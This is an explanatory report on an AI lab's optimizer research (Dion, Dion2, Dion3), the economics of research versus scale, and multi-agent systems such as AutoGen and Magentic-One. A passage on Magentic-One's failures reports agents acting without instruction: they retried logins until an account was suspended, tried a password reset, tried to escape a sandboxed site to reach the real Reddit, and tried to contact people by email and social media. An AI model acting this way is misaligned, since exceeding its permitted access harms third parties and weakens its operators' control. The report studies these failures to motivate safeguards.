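Dion changes only the optimizer, the rule that turns computed errors into changes to a model's parameters, so a company could use it to train a model it has already designed. Next-Latent Prediction and the Full Bandwidth Transformer, by contrast, change what a model learns or how it is built. John Langford and others at AI Frontiers published the first version of Dion in April 2025. The third version, Dion3, followed in August 2026, shortly before the lab moved.

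### What an optimizer does

After each batch of training text, the computer works out the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each parameter. The simplest optimizer moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

W ← W − ηG

W is a matrix (a table) of parameters, G is its gradient, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Most optimizers replace G with momentum, a running total of gradients in which older ones count for less, to reduce the effect of noise in any one batch. AdamW, the usual choice for nearly a decade, also adjusts each parameter's step based on the size of its recent gradients.

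A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split its matrices and give each chip a piece. They also run several copies of the model on different text and average the gradients. AdamW works well with split matrices because each chip can update its own piece without data from the others. An optimizer that needs the whole matrix has to collect the pieces first, which takes time at every step.

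### Muon and orthonormal updates

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in late 2024, is an optimizer of this second kind. A neural network layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and how much an update changes the output depends on the direction of the input. Suppose the momentum matrix M has the rows (4, 5) and (5, 4). It turns the input (1, 1) into (9, 9), which is nine times as long, and the input (1, −1) into (−1, 1), which is the same length. An update proportional to M would therefore change the layer's output nine times as much for the first input as for the second. The learning rate has to be low enough for the first input, so the model learns little about the second.

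The singular value decomposition separates these directions from the amounts of stretching:

M = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the corresponding output directions, and Σ contains the stretching factors, or singular values, here 9 and 1. Muon replaces every singular value with 1, which leaves the orthonormal matrix UVᵀ. In the example, this matrix has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). It turns (1, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (−1, 1), so both outputs keep their direction but now have the same length.

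An exact decomposition is slow on AI chips. Muon approximates UVᵀ by a method called Newton-Schulz iteration, which needs only multiplication and addition. It scales the momentum matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeats this step five times:

X ← aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round leaves U and V unchanged and turns a singular value s into as + bs³ + cs⁵. With a = 15/8, b = −10/8 and c = 3/8, for example, 0.5 becomes 0.79 after one round and 0.98 after two. Muon uses coefficients that bring small values close to 1 faster.

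According to Microsoft's 2025 blog post *Dion*, several companies reported that Muon halved the computing power they needed for a given result. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters.

### The cost of orthonormalizing a full matrix

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is at least n, Muon's five rounds take about 20mn² + 10n³ arithmetic operations. Doubling both dimensions multiplies the number of parameters by four and the number of operations by eight. With AdamW, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

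In *Dion*, Ahn, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect on Meta's Llama 3 405B. The model's largest matrices measure 53,248 by 16,384, and an H100 chip needs about a second to orthonormalize one. Each group of chips has 24 of these matrices, so over about a million training steps Muon would add 278 days to the training run. This is a worst case for one program, Moonshot's published code, in which all 1,024 chips in a group repeat the same calculation. Chips can instead divide the matrices among themselves, which requires more communication, and the New York researchers later released a version of Muon that does this.

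### How Dion works

Dion orthonormalizes only the strongest r directions of the momentum matrix. For a weight matrix X, it stores the momentum M and a narrow matrix Q, whose r columns are the input directions it found in the previous step. It then does the following:

1. B = M + G adds the new gradient to the momentum.
2. P = orth(BQ) finds r output directions and makes them perpendicular and of length 1.
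3. R = BᵀP finds the matching input directions.
4. M ← B − (1 − μ)PRᵀ reduces the part of the momentum that these directions capture.
5. Q ← R, with each column scaled to length 1.
6. X ← X − η√(m/n) PQᵀ updates the weights.

Steps 2 and 3 are one round of power iteration, which finds the strongest directions of a matrix by repeated multiplication. In the example above, multiplying (1, 0) by M gives (4, 5), and multiplying that by Mᵀ gives (41, 40), which is very close to the strongest direction, (1, 1). Momentum changes slowly, so Dion can start from the previous Q and do just one round per training step. In a test with 120-million-parameter models, this worked about as well as an exact decomposition.

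Step 4 is called error feedback. With μ = 0.95, it removes 5 percent of the captured part and leaves everything else in the momentum. Suppose a weak direction receives a gradient of 0.1 at every step. Ordinary momentum with the same decay would level off at about 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. In Dion, the momentum in that direction keeps growing by 0.1 per step until it is strong enough to be among the r directions Dion uses. Without error feedback, the small models got much worse when the researchers cut r from a half to a quarter of the model's width.

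The method's one mathematical weakness is that its update is only approximately orthonormal. Step 5 scales the columns of R to the same length but doesn't make them perpendicular, and a single round of power iteration doesn't guarantee that they already are. *Orth-Dion* (2026) replaces the scaling with a full orthogonalization.

Dion's main advantage on many chips is that each chip can multiply its own piece of B by a piece of the narrow matrix, and the chips then exchange and add up only the small results. Copies of the model trained on different text can keep different momentum matrices, because averaging the small products gives the same result as averaging the full matrices first. Ahn and colleagues proved that the split calculation gives the same update as running it on a single chip, apart from rounding.

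For one of Llama's large matrices, r could be 1,024, a sixteenth of the shorter side. With Muon or AdamW, the copies of the model have to exchange the whole gradient at every step, and with Dion only two narrow matrices:

full gradient: 53,248 × 16,384 ≈ 872 million numbers

Dion: (53,248 + 16,384) × 1,024 ≈ 71 million numbers

That is a twelfth as much. The arithmetic falls further, from about 330 trillion operations for Muon to

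8mnr + 6.5mr² + 2.2r³ ≈ 7.5 trillion

or 44 times fewer, even before Dion divides the work among chips. The saving in time is smaller, because chips run Muon's plain multiplications much more efficiently than some of Dion's operations. Microsoft projected that Dion would make the optimizer step for this model about ten times faster than Muon at this rank.

### Dion against Muon and AdamW

Ahn and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 3 billion parameters on web text. At 3 billion parameters, Dion roughly matched Muon when r was a half or a quarter of the model's width. It did slightly worse when r was a sixteenth of the width, but the gap shrank as the models grew, which is encouraging for much larger ones.

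The size of the batch also mattered. The table shows how many steps 120-million-parameter models needed to reach the same loss.

| Tokens per batch | AdamW | Muon | Dion, full rank | Dion, quarter rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 14,172 | 18,017 | 16,662 | 17,209 |
| 4.2 million | 2,248 | 1,318 | 1,062 | 1,631 |
| 16.8 million | 1,577 | 870 | 663 | 1,118 |

AdamW performed best with the smallest batch size, and full-rank Dion performed best with the two larger ones. Quarter-rank Dion, which reduces communication much more than full-rank Dion, needed more steps than Muon at both larger sizes. Developers using Dion therefore have to choose between better learning and less communication.

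The researchers also measured training time for a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 H100 chips. Full-rank Dion reached a given loss two to three times as fast as AdamW and also beat Muon. But the comparison somewhat favored Dion. For parameters that don't form ordinary weight matrices, such as embeddings, the Dion run used the optimizer Lion, while the Muon run used Adam. In smaller tests, the team had found that Lion worked better than Adam with Dion and probably would with Muon too. Some of Dion's lead over AdamW came from its lower memory use, which allowed larger batches.

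On models with 120 million parameters, Dion took longer per update than Muon without a significant gain in quality. It also did worse than DeMo, an earlier optimizer for slow connections, when the researchers compressed the updates to a sixty-fourth of their size or less. They designed a two-stage version of Dion that did better than DeMo at even stronger compression, but this version roughly doubled the optimizer's computation and memory use.

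### Dion2: selecting rows

Another group then simplified Dion with an optimizer called Trion, which takes its directions from a fixed set of wave patterns. Trion performed better than Dion even though its directions approximate the momentum less closely. In *Dion2*, Ahn, Amsel and Langford (2025) concluded that an optimizer doesn't need to find the best directions as long as error feedback preserves what it leaves out.

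Dion2 therefore dropped power iteration. At each step, it selects a fraction of the rows (or columns) of the momentum matrix, usually those with the largest entries, and applies Muon's method only to them. It updates only the matching rows of the weights. Only the selected rows' momentum decays, so momentum in the other rows builds up until Dion2 selects them.

In tests with 300-million-parameter models, Dion2 fell behind Dion at first but finished with a lower loss. When Dion2 used a quarter of the matrix, choosing rows at random worked almost as well as choosing the largest, with a final loss of 2.930 compared with 2.926. When the researchers let all rows decay, the loss rose sharply, which supports their view that Dion2 works mainly because of error feedback.

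Dion2 still learned slightly less well than Muon. After training on 100 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.635 with Dion2 using a quarter of the matrix, and 2.623 with Muon. The researchers called these experiments preliminary and used the same learning rate for both methods.

### Dion3: faster at every level

*Dion3* (Amsel, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the selection of rows and also made the rest of the calculation more efficient. It added a step from NorMuon, a variant of Muon that evens out the size of updates across neurons.

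They also rearranged Newton-Schulz iteration. It normally multiplies the full rectangular matrix in every round, but the same result follows from

UVᵀ = (XXᵀ)^(−1/2) X

XXᵀ is square and its sides are only as long as the shorter side of X, so the computer can do most of the work on this smaller matrix. XXᵀ is also symmetric, so the chip can calculate one half and copy it to the other. The first version of this method was unusable because rounding errors produced small negative values that grew until training failed. Recalculating XXᵀ after the second round solved the problem. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the rearrangement and symmetry together reduce the number of operations from 90n³ to 38n³, even with the recalculation.

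Finally, Dion3 sends all matrices of the same shape between chips together. This shortened Muon's optimizer step by 35 percent for a 1-billion-parameter model on eight chips, but by only 2 to 6 percent in the other three setups tested.

These changes together cut the optimizer step for a 7-billion-parameter model on four Nvidia GH200 chips from 361 to 60 milliseconds when Dion3 used a quarter of the rows. The step still took about four times as long as AdamW's, compared with 26 times for Muon's. The effect on total training time depends on the model. Amsel and colleagues estimated that standard orthonormalization would take about 2 percent of the time when pretraining Kimi K2, but 17 percent when fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 32 chips. Making orthonormalization six times faster would cut total training time by less than 2 percent in the first case and about 14 percent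 in the second.

Dion3 also trained models better than the method it was meant to approximate. The researchers tuned NorMuon carefully on 1-billion-parameter models and found that Dion3 reached a final loss about 0.01 lower. They then trained larger models on 10 billion tokens each, with Dion3 using a quarter of the rows. Accuracy is the average over 12 standard tests.

| Parameters | Loss, NorMuon | Loss, Dion3 | Accuracy, NorMuon | Accuracy, Dion3 |
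|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.269 | 2.257 | 53.9% | 54.9% |
| 4 billion | 2.243 | 2.232 | 55.2% | 54.9% |
| 7 billion | 2.220 | 2.206 | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| 14 billion | 2.189 | 2.162 | 57.4% | 58.1% |

Two corrections may explain why Dion3 beat its baseline when Dion2 had not. Updating fewer rows makes the whole step smaller, and the researchers found that the best learning rate rises to compensate:

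η_f = η / √f

With a quarter of the rows (f = 1/4), the learning rate should be twice Muon's, but Dion2 used the same rate as Muon. An early version of Dion3 also lost accuracy because it rounded the weights too often during an update.

The 14-billion-parameter result is the best evidence that any of the New York group's methods works beyond very small models, and the lead in loss was largest at that size. But the model was trained on 10 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, while the first Dion paper used about 20 per parameter for most of its models. The lead could shrink or disappear in a full training run. Amsel and colleagues were surprised by the improvement and wrote that further work was needed to determine how widely it holds.

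Dion3 also dropped support for tensor parallelism, in which several chips share the calculations within a single layer. Developers who train very large models often need tensor parallelism. Only the first Dion works with it, though Microsoft describes that version as a "legacy" implementation in its guide to the software.

### Use outside the lab

NVIDIA supports Dion and Dion2 in its NeMo AutoModel library, and the code library for the Allen Institute's OLMo models offers the first version as an option, according to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.optim.dion*. This makes Dion easy to try, but no company seems to have publicly reported training an important model with it, whereas the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-5 both used Muon.

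Companies that already use Muon at scale may have less reason to switch. Moonshot built Kimi K2 mostly from small matrices and split it among chips in a way that suited Muon, so orthonormalization already added little overhead. Dion3 should help more when a model contains large matrices or a company can't arrange its chips around the optimizer. Its faster version of Newton-Schulz iteration may be the easiest part to adopt, since Amsel and colleagues released it as a separate package Muon users can install without changing how their models learn.

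## Does research or scale give the better return?

Langford's disagreement with Microsoft AI was largely about money. The division put scale first, and he thought scaling alone wasted much of what the industry spends. Judging between them requires knowing the gains from more computing power and the gains from using a better method in a very large model. The gains from computing power are much easier to forecast.

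### Forecasting with a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to several training runs, that relates a model's loss to the resources spent on training it. The best-known ones for language models date from 2020 and 2022. In November 2026 Xiong and colleagues, who had tested the Full Bandwidth Transformer from outside the lab, used one of the simplest:

L(C) = aC^(−γ)

L is the loss on text the model hasn't seen, C is the computation used for training, and a and γ are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The larger γ is, the faster the loss falls as C grows.

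Their three standard models show how a forecast works. The models used 61, 102 and 162 million parameters per token and trained on 48, 81 and 128 billion tokens. If parameters times tokens serves as a rough measure of computation, the second model took 2.82 times as much as the first, and the loss fell from 2.058 to 1.940. That gives

γ = ln(2.058 / 1.940) / ln 2.82 ≈ 0.057

The third model took 2.52 times as much computation as the second, so the law predicts a loss of 1.940 × 2.52^(−0.057) ≈ 1.841. Xiong and colleagues measured 1.846. The forecast was off by 0.005, while the loss fell by 0.094. At this rate, doubling the computation lowers the loss by about 4 percent.

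Such a curve forecasts loss, not what customers will pay for the model, and it can mislead a company that extends it too far. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers increase the size of a model faster than the amount of training text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the earlier mistake partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Without the research that corrected it, a company following the 2020 advice would have wasted more computing power as its models grew.

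### How much progress came from better methods

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Computing power grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period. Measured in powers of ten, methods contributed 4.3 and computing power 7, so methods account for a little under two-fifths of the combined gain. The estimate for methods may be too high by a factor of ten because of a bias in the historical data, which would reduce their share to about a third.

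To find out where these gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the switch to transformers from the older LSTM design, gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes together achieved only 7.9. A company that adopts ten published improvements therefore shouldn't expect a combined gain equal to the product of the ten published figures.

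The switch to transformers was different because its value grew with scale. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at reaching a fairly high loss and 29 times as efficient at reaching a lower one. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 computing budgets, they attribute 88 percent of the progress they could reconstruct, on a logarithmic scale, to this switch and Chinchilla scaling. They extrapolate a long way, since their largest transformer had 29 million parameters.

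Dozens of clever ideas added very little, which supports the case for scale. But a company that had only built larger LSTMs after 2017 would have fallen further behind with every increase in its budget. Small labs have a different problem, because the transformer, the most valuable idea of the decade, would have looked much less valuable than it was at the model sizes they can afford.

Advocates of scale also argue that most new methods fail in larger models or help them less. The share that fail is hard to establish, because researchers seldom publish failures. Gundlach and colleagues found that newer transformer components gave about the same gain at every model size they tried, but all the models were tiny. WeChat AI, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, has tested much larger models with Hidden Decoding, a method that makes a model do more internal work on each token without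 enlarging its main network. It raised scores on all nine benchmarks in models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters. The largest gain was 4.2 points in the smaller model and 2.1 in the larger. The method may help larger models less, though a stronger model also has less room to improve on a test. The method also uses extra computation, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell whether it saves money.

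Estimates of recent efficiency gains are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the yearly gain at a factor of four to eight, depending on the models and the measure, but one of its intervals runs from 1, which means no progress, to 10. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year. Methods and computing power may therefore have contributed about equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes, for lack of data, that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been much slower for models trained with little computing power.

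Some of the progress from methods comes from better selection of training data, which Langford counts as part of scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this gain is at most threefold and call it highly uncertain.

### ByteDance's Recycler

Langford's own evidence was *Recycler* (2026), which ByteDance's AI division, Seed, had published on 25 October, twelve days before his post. The idea came from a kind of multi-token prediction in which a small extra network, called a head, drafts the tokens that follow the next one. The head receives the latest token and the main model's hidden state. ByteDance found that a head with about 2 percent of the main model's parameters reached a loss similar to that of a separate model with about 25 percent. A small head can do this because the hidden state already contains the results of the main model's computation.

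Recycler returns that state to the main model itself. In the form that Xiong and colleagues describe, the input for each new token is

uₜ = eₜ + W · norm(hₜ₋₁)

Here eₜ is the token's embedding, hₜ₋₁ is the top layer's hidden state from the previous position, norm scales that state to a standard size, and W is a table of learned numbers. Recycler adds the state to the embedding, while the Full Bandwidth Transformer uses the token to control how much of the state gets through.

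ByteDance tried the design in pretraining, in fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning, the stage that the New York group had not tested. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics, and when feedback started early in training. Even when feedback started later, ByteDance's models outperformed others with two to three times as many parameters.

Langford drew a weaker conclusion from this result, writing only that a related design "might be comparable to a model of twice the size". The abstract doesn't name the larger models, though, or give their sizes or the amount of text they were trained on. These details matter because a large model trained on too little text is easy to outperform.

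Xiong and colleagues partially checked this by adding Recycler's kind of feedback to a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 billion parameters. The loss fell by 0.019, compared with 0.013 for the Full Bandwidth Transformer. By the scaling law above, a standard model would need about 18 percent more computation to improve by 0.019. This gain is much smaller than the gain from doubling the model's size, and training with feedback took about 25 percent more computing resources. The test was not a replication, because it used feedback only in the last quarter of training and measured loss rather than the reasoning skills on which ByteDance reported the best results. Langford's cautious reading fairly reflects what ByteDance reported, but the independent evidence so far supports a much smaller gain.

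In the same experiments, the benefit showed little sign of fading as models grew. Xiong and colleagues' own design, which feeds back several layers, helped both their smallest and largest models about as much as 23 percent more computation would have, although the largest took seven times as much computation to train as the smallest. But the design's extra training pass used about that much additional computation. They concluded that a company free to increase both model size and data would do about as well by using the extra computation to train a larger ordinary model.

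Feedback is more attractive when fresh text is scarce. In *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues treat a model with feedback as an ordinary transformer with more parameters. They found that feedback becomes worthwhile within four passes over the same text, provided there is enough text per parameter.

It also helps a company that spends more on running a model than on training it, because feedback adds very little to the compute needed to write each token. But reading the prompt with feedback takes more compute than reading it once without. When Xiong and colleagues had the Full Bandwidth Transformer read a 1,024-token prompt with feedback, its advantage over a standard model was 0.014. The advantage fell to 0.004 when the model read the prompt once without feedback. They had left out the training step that Wang and colleagues designed for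 this situation, because it raised the loss elsewhere.

### What halving the cost would be worth

Langford asked what it would be worth to halve the cost of training and running models, "given that the industry has investments approaching a trillion dollars". He left the calculation to his readers:

value = investment × share affected × saving

The simplest estimate assumes that the whole trillion pays for training and running language models, that companies haven't spent it yet, and that they all adopt the method. Halving the cost then saves 500 billion dollars. In practice, some of the money pays for other kinds of AI, and a new method can't recover what companies have already spent on chips. If the method affects half of the investment, it saves 250 billion dollars.

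Feedback would cut the cost of training by 37.5 percent. A model half the size, trained on the same text, needs half the computation in each pass, but the extra passes raise the total to 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 of the original. Running the model would cost about 50 percent less, so if companies spent equal amounts on training and running models, they would save about 44 percent overall.

The saving might also shrink as models grow. Suppose it is 50 percent at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size. It would then be 12.5 percent at 100 billion parameters and 6.25 percent at a trillion. If companies spend equally on models of these two sizes, the average saving is 9.4 percent.

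| Saving | If it affects all of the trillion | If it affects half |
|---|---|---|
| One half | $500 billion | $250 billion |
| One third | $333 billion | $167 billion |
| Shrinking with size (9.4% on average) | $94 billion | $47 billion |

Even the lowest figure is very large, but it covers the whole industry, and competitors can use a published method as easily as the company that paid for it. To decide whether to fund a lab, a company should look at its own share of the savings. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (Deng and Zhang, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that ByteDance's management was considering capital spending of 70 billion dollars for 2026. A saving of 9.4 percent on half of that would be 3.3 billion dollars. If a lab of 50 people cost half a billion dollars a year, including its chips, a chance of about 15 percent of finding such a method in a given year would justify the expense, even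 if the company benefited for only one year. Nobody knows the real chance, so this calculation doesn't prove Langford right, but it does show that the odds don't have to be very good.

### Why a large company gains more from research

A company can invest in both research and scale. If a method lets each chip do the work of 1.2 chips, a company with a thousand chips gains the equivalent of 200 more, and a company with a million gains 200,000. Finding the method costs both companies the same, so those that spend the most on scale have the most to gain from research. Their advantage is even greater when a method becomes more valuable with scale, as transformers did.

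Research does take chips away from training. If a company uses a share x of its computing power for experiments and they make training m times as efficient, it comes out ahead when

(1 − x) × m > 1

If the company uses a tenth of its chips for research, the experiments have to improve training efficiency by more than 11 percent to make up for the chips taken from training. Xiong and colleagues calculate that for a model of fixed size, their design needs about 10 percent less computation than ordinary training, an efficiency gain of 10 percent after counting the extra pass. That would be slightly too little in a single training run, but the company could use the design again in the next one.

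ByteDance combines research and scale. Zhu Wenjia, a leader of Seed, said on 3 December 2026 that the company had declined to invest in other developers of general models to concentrate its resources on scaling. Deng and Zhang report that he also called computing efficiency a main line of research, because ByteDance has fewer resources than the leading labs. In early 2025 Seed set up Seed Edge, a long-term research unit exempt from targets and performance reviews. That October the unit's researchers released Ouro, a model that runs each token through the same layers several times. Almost a year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was reported to use a similar design.

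Zhu admitted that ByteDance was still clearly behind OpenAI and Anthropic, so its example doesn't prove it has found the best balance between research and scale. But the experiments Langford relied on came from a company as committed to scale as the one he left.

### A test at 100 billion parameters

Langford's example needs to be tested in a much larger model. A company could train standard and feedback models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, increase the training text in proportion, and measure how much computation the standard design needs to match the feedback design at each size. If the ratio stayed near 2 up to 100 billion, his claim about halving costs would hold at the sizes where companies spend most of their money. At around 1.2, feedback would do little more than offset the cost of its own training, and the savings would come mainly from running the model. If the ratio fell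 steadily toward 1, that would favor spending the money on scale. Both designs should also be trained with reinforcement learning and tested on long prompts, since companies use their models that way.

Nearly all of the computation goes into the largest size. A company that is already training a standard model with 100 billion parameters could do the test with much less extra computation. It could start the feedback model from a copy of the standard model taken three-quarters of the way through training, as Xiong and colleagues did. Training that copy for the remaining quarter, with two passes, takes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 of a full run. The company could then use its own scaling law to estimate the loss that a standard model would have reached with the same total computation. AI Frontiers could not have done this by itself, but a division that trains large models could. ByteDance found that feedback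 works better when it starts early, so a good result from such a late start would be convincing, but a poor one might be due to the late start.

This would show the value of one method, but the return on research in general depends on how many ideas fail for each one that works. A company could measure that by recording every method it tries at 1 billion parameters and counting how many still help at 100 billion.

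## Agents that divide up work, browse the web and use computers

AI Frontiers could test ideas about agents without first training a large model because it could use OpenAI's. The lab's early agent systems were programs built around those models, and its own contribution was how the programs divided up the work. From 2025 it also trained small models to do some of the same tasks for a few cents per task. The lab measured several of these changes separately, which helps distinguish gains from better methods from gains from better models.

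### AutoGen: agents that exchange messages

AutoGen is an open-source library for writing programs in which several agents solve a task by sending each other messages. Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) described it in *AutoGen* in August 2023, two months before the lab started. The first author, Qingyun Wu, worked at Pennsylvania State University, and the corresponding author, Chi Wang, at Microsoft Research. They had published a machine learning library together in 2021 and probably started AutoGen, though the paper doesn't cover its history. Ahmed Awadallah was a co-author. In its notice, Microsoft credits the lab with AutoGen, as it does with the Phi models, though work on both began before the lab existed.

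The simplest AutoGen program has two agents. The assistant is a language model that writes answers and code. The user proxy passes on whatever the person types, and if the person types nothing, it runs the assistant's code and returns the output. Suppose somebody asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 100. The proxy sends the question to the assistant, which replies with a program that uses a mathematics library. The proxy runs the program, which fails because the library is missing, and sends back the error message. The assistant then writes a program that doesn't need the library, and the proxy runs it and returns 1060. The assistant states the answer and adds the word "TERMINATE", which ends the exchange.

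Each AutoGen agent replies automatically to every message until it reaches a stopping condition, so developers don't need a separate program to control what happens next. For larger groups, AutoGen provides a manager that picks the next agent to reply.

One of the paper's experiments tested whether dividing the work improves results. It used OptiGuide, an existing program that answers questions about supply chains, such as what it would cost to stop shipping from one supplier to a particular coffee roastery. In the AutoGen version, one agent writes code, another checks whether the code is safe, and a third coordinates them. Wu and colleagues compared this version with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. Using separate agents raised the F1 score for spotting unsafe code, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by 8 percent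 with GPT-4 and by 35 percent with the weaker GPT-3.5.

The library's early success exposed problems in its design. According to Kowatek's *Microsoft’s AutoGen update boosts AI agents with cross-language interoperability and observability*, Microsoft's researchers wrote that users had struggled with "architectural constraints", an inefficient programming interface and few ways to debug or intervene in a running program. Version 0.4 was a complete rewrite, which NeurIPS's *AutoGen 0.4* dates to October 2024. Its lower layer is event-driven, so each agent responds to messages and other events as they arrive (Microsoft, 2025). A second layer on top provides ready-made conversations like the one above. Agents written in Python can also work with agents written for .NET, Microsoft's programming platform.

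### Magentic-One: a lead agent with two ledgers

AutoGen lets developers design their own teams of agents. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) uses its new version to build one fixed team for many kinds of task. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs, and ComputerTerminal runs them. The first three use a language model, and ComputerTerminal only carries out commands.

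The Orchestrator keeps two records. The task ledger contains the known facts, the facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan. At every step, the Orchestrator answers five questions in the progress ledger: whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next, and what that agent should do.

GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, has a question that shows why this might help. It asks which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east, with the names in alphabetical order. Magentic-One would handle it roughly like this:

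1. The Orchestrator notes that it has to look up the birthplaces and their coordinates and then work out the two extremes. It may also write down Honolulu as a guess from the model's memory.
2. It makes a plan and assigns each step to a specialist.
3. WebSurfer finds a list of birthplaces and reports back with a screenshot and a description of the page.
4. WebSurfer looks for the coordinates but keeps repeating a search that finds nothing. The Orchestrator adds one to a counter each time the team loops or stalls.
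5. When the counter passes two, the Orchestrator writes down what went wrong and what it has learned, and revises the plan. All the agents clear their memory of the conversation and start on the new plan, which might send WebSurfer to a different site.
6. Coder writes a program that sorts the cities by longitude, and ComputerTerminal runs it.
7. The Orchestrator reviews the whole record and gives the two names in alphabetical order, or its best guess if time has run out.

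The team solved 38 percent of GAIA's test questions using GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024. GPT-4 alone had solved about 7 percent, and people solve 92 percent. On AssistantBench, a set of time-consuming web searches, the team's accuracy was 27.7 percent. Both results were statistically comparable to those of the best systems at the time. Using only GPT-4o, the team completed 32.8 percent of tasks on WebArena's imitation websites, where two other systems did better. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest.

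Fourney and colleagues also tested the system after replacing or removing agents. Performance on GAIA fell by 31 percent when they replaced the Orchestrator with a simple program that only chose the next speaker, and by 21 to 39 percent when they removed specialists. The remaining agents sometimes compensated, as when FileSurfer, without Coder and ComputerTerminal, read a program and predicted its output.

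The system did better against its rivals on hard tasks than on easy ones, perhaps because planning and delegation create extra chances for error when a task needs only a few steps. It was also slow and expensive, taking dozens of model calls, tens of minutes and perhaps several dollars per task. The agents kept no memory between tasks, so they had to work out the same steps over and over, which the team described as "exhausting and frustrating to watch".

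### What went wrong, and what Magentic-UI added

When the team had GPT-4o sort the errors in Magentic-One's logs, the most common was persisting with an approach that had already failed, followed by declaring a task finished without checking the result. The ledgers were supposed to prevent both errors but only reduced them.

Some of the agents' behavior was risky. After a setup mistake kept some of them from logging in to a test website, they tried so often that the site suspended the account, and then they tried to reset its password. Others recognized that an imitation of Reddit wasn't the real site and tried to reach the real one, until a network restriction stopped them. In a few cases, agents tried to get help from people by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors or, once, drafting a freedom of information request. They failed because they lacked the necessary accounts or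 tools, or because someone watching stopped them. Nobody had told the agents to do any of this, and most of these steps would be reasonable for a determined human assistant. Fourney and colleagues concluded that agents should have as few permissions as possible and should check with a person before doing anything hard to undo.

The lab's next system, *Magentic-UI* (2025), is an open-source web interface that gives people a larger role in working with a team of agents. The lab argues in its paper that imperfect agents are more useful when a person can guide them. In co-planning, the user and the agents agree on a plan before work starts. In co-tasking, they share the work, and the user can step in partway through. Action guards ask the user to approve sensitive actions, which would have included the attempted password reset. The system also has a long-term memory, which Magentic-One lacked,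 and can run several tasks at once.

How much this helps depends on how often the agents interrupt. A user who has to approve every click saves little time and may start approving without reading. The lab tested the system on benchmarks, with simulated users, with real people and against deliberate attacks. It presented the system as a prototype for studying such questions.

### Fara-7B: one small model instead of a team

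In November 2025 the lab replaced the team of agents with a single model for web tasks. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Fara-7B* that teams of agents are difficult to deploy and probably too expensive to run at scale. A model with 7 billion parameters costs far less, and running it on the user's computer reduces delays and keeps personal data there.

The group still used its team of agents, but to generate training data. Language models can learn to write from text on the internet, but there is no comparably large collection of records showing how people click through websites, and paying people to produce them is slow and expensive. A program called FaraGen had agents invent tasks, solve them and check the results. It turned existing web pages into training material, much as AgentInstruct had turned documents into exercises.

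About 28 percent of the tasks started from web addresses that the team chose by category. For example, a model given the page for a film produced the task of booking two tickets for it at a particular cinema in New York. The model proposed several tasks for each page and kept those that were useful, clear, checkable and possible without logging in. When the team didn't enforce these rules, up to 29 percent of the results were unusable tasks, such as making a phone call or booking a flight to no stated destination. Another 67 percent of the tasks came from an agent that opened a random website and adjusted its task as it explored. These tasks were easier and usually took five or six actions, whereas buying several items took about 50.

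The Orchestrator and WebSurfer from Magentic-One then attempted the tasks. The team measured how successive changes affected their success on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on popular websites:

| Change (each added to those above) | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting version, with o4-mini as WebSurfer | 33% |
| Orchestrator sees all earlier actions | 37% |
| o3 replaces o4-mini | 45% |
| WebSurfer sees all earlier actions | 49% |
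| Retry after browser errors | 53% |
| More reliable browser hosting | 55% |
| GPT-5 replaces o3 | 60% |

Of the 27 points gained, 13 came from stronger OpenAI models and 14 from the lab's engineering. This is a fairly direct comparison of the two sources of progress.

Three language-model judges assessed which attempts were good enough for training. One checked that the actions and final answer fitted the task. Another wrote a list of criteria, gave points for each and required a score of at least 80 percent. The third compared the answer with the most relevant screenshots to catch details that the agents had made up.

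Compared with human judgment, the judges wrongly accepted 16.7 percent of failed attempts and wrongly rejected 18.4 percent of successful ones. These errors matter most for difficult tasks. If only 20 of 100 attempts succeeded, the judges would accept about 16 of those and about 13 of the 80 failures, so nearly half of the accepted attempts would be failures. That share was probably much smaller in the full dataset, which consists mostly of easy tasks.

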